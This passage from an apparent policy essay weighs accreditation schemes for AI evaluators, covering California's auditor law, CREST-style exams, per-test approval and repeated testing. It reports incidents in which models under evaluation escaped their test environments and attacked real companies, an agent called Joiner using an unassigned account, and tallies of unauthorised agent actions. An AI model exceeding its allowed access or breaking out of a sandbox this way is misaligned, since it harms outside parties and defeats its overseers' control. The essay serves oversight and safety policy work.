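| Skill | Key staff must pass exams | No exam, though the law requires a competent team |
| Method | CREST reviews it | The auditor files its procedure and may redact trade secrets |
| Independence | CREST reviews the company's conflict-of-interest policy | The law bans interests likely to impair objectivity, but allows a reasonable fee from the client |
| Complaints | CREST investigates | The agency may investigate |
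| Heaviest penalty | Expulsion | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general |

An auditor registers by filing its contact details, its certificates, a short description of its services, the laws it audits against and its standard procedure. The procedure must explain the basis for any claims the auditor makes about its accuracy. The law doesn't require the agency to check any of this before issuing a registration number, and the agency must state prominently that registration is not an endorsement.

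The rules on conduct are stronger. Auditors can't audit their own work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject at the same company in the past 12 months. Their reports must disclose any gaps in their evidence or access, much as Transluce and Apollo have agreed to do. But the legislature weakened one rule. Earlier drafts banned auditors from taking a job with the audited company for a year after the audit, while the final law only stops individuals from seeking or accepting one while they are working on it. An auditor could therefore write a lenient report and apply for a job at the company as soon as it is finished.

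Anyone can report an auditor's bad work through the agency's website. Before removing an auditor for a violation, the agency must give it notice and a reasonable opportunity to correct the violation or contest the decision. The chapter sets no fines of its own. Licensed accountants answer to the state's accountancy board instead.

Removal would be a serious penalty, because the auditor could no longer legally sell covered audits in California, but somebody has to complain first. The audit report goes to the audited company, and the law doesn't require a copy for the agency. A developer that received a flattering report would have no reason to complain, so the most likely source of a complaint is an employee of the auditor, whom the law protects from retaliation.

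At a legislative hearing on an earlier draft, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature because no objective standards existed for judging auditors, according to a summary by Citizen Portal. The Chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but it described the problem accurately. The law tells auditors to follow recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". A supporter from the Transparency Coalition called the bill a good first step and compared AI auditors with those who check financial statements.

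Newsom ordered the agency on 18 September to move faster than the law requires. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* gives two dates for the new deadline to open the register, 1 May and 1 December 2027. The agency may adopt further professional standards, so it could later add an exam or a review of methods without a new law.

### Whether accreditation would have prevented the accidents

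Irregular would probably have passed an accreditation like CREST's. Four leading developers had trusted it with unreleased models. It had a procedure for checking the names of invented companies, and an assessor reading its policies would have had no reason to expect that procedure to fail. An exam might not have helped either, because the staff of two expert companies had each made a wrong assumption about the other company's work.

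Irregular would very likely have found the mistake if accreditation had required it to test the internet connection before every evaluation and record the result. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that this was a matter of "basic control measures". But nobody had written that requirement down for the whole industry before the accidents, and an accreditation scheme set up in 2025 might easily have left it out.

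Testers would also have to be able to meet such a condition within the developers' deadlines. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. A tester with so little time will be tempted to skip a check that has never found anything. The developer sets the deadline, so a scheme that binds only the tester would not address one cause of skipped checks.

Accreditation would have helped more after the accidents. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* reports that Irregular had told all the developers by late July, but the public learned about Google's case in September. Google hadn't thought its case worth disclosing because it saw no harm to the companies, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Irregular says it deliberately waited for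 its customers to comment before publishing its own account. Accreditation rules could have required a tester to tell the accreditation body and the supervisor within a day or two, whatever its customers preferred.

That duty would need a definition of an accident. The American agencies' practices define one as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits. It is debatable whether a model acted without instructions if it was told to attack a company and attacked a real one of the same name. A scheme for testers should instead cover any contact with a real outside system that the test plan didn't allow.

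Outsiders currently depend on what developers choose to disclose. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions during training or evaluation that four developers disclosed between July and October. His own tally of reports and documented cases is over 80. Mitiga's commercial interest may bias that figure, but a central register of accidents would settle how many cases there have been.

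### Accrediting the test instead of the tester

The Irregular accidents came from faults in particular tests, which suggests that somebody should approve each test, not just the company running it. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary, argues that every evaluation should leave a "receipt", modelled on the records that software companies keep of each change to a live system: which version ran, with what settings, and who approved it. An evaluator that discovered a wrong setting three months later could then tell each client whether it had affected their results.

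For Wexcombe, the test manager would get the receipt for the environment before the attack started. Approval would lapse if anyone changed the model, the instructions or the network. Software could do most of the checking, so approval needn't take weeks, but it would find only the faults that someone had thought to check for.

Under a system of licensing with liability, the state would license evaluators and make them pay for the damage they cause, which would give insurers their own reasons to inspect test environments. This suits accidents like Irregular's, where a known victim has measurable losses. It does little about an evaluator who misses a dangerous ability, because years may pass before anyone is harmed and it may be impossible to prove that a better test would have found the ability. Liability could also drive out small nonprofits, which tend to have weaker commercial ties to developers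 than the companies that could afford the insurance.

If the supervisor appointed the testers, as the European Commission can for an evaluation under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, they would have less reason to please the developer, but they wouldn't necessarily be more careful. AISI had an accident even though it doesn't depend on developers for its income.

The supervisor could also have a second team repeat a sample of tests, as engineers did for Gujarat's pollution audits. Wexcombe's first team saw Joiner use an unassigned account in 4 of 200 runs. If the second team sees this in 6 of 200 runs, chance could easily explain the difference, but if it sees it in 20, chance is a very unlikely explanation and the supervisor should ask what the first team did differently.

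The second team should do some runs with the first team's settings and some with its own. Reusing the first team's settings would expose a false report but also repeat any mistake in them, such as an instruction that made Joiner suspect a test. New settings could reveal that mistake, but the results might also differ for harmless reasons.

Repeating tests is probably the best way to check the quality of results, and approving each test is probably the best protection against accidents. Both can be done before everyone agrees on a single method, but they require a supervisor with technical staff. Repeating tests also requires extra testers, who are scarce.

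### Starting with an imperfect scheme

CBEST was also imperfect when it began. The Bank of England started it without an exam that predicted who would test a bank well, and there is still no such exam. Running the scheme gave supervisors experience of judging testers that they couldn't have gained by writing standards.

But a scheme for AI evaluators can't build on an established profession the way CBEST could, so existing evaluators would have to write the standards for an early scheme, and they might write them to suit themselves. Accreditation could also mislead people. Wexcombe's customers, for example, might take a certificate showing that its testers were careful as a sign that its agent was safe.

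A scheme could limit both problems by starting with the safety practices that evaluators already agree on. Anthropic's practices and AISI's changes both include control of internet access and live monitoring, and the American guidance is similar. An accreditation body could require these measures, examine people in them and make accredited companies report every accident. It could state on each certificate that the certificate covers only the safe conduct of tests, and rely on repeated tests to check the accuracy of results. Once several teams had repeated one another's work for a year or two, their results would show which methods gave consistent answers, and the body could begin to examine people in those.
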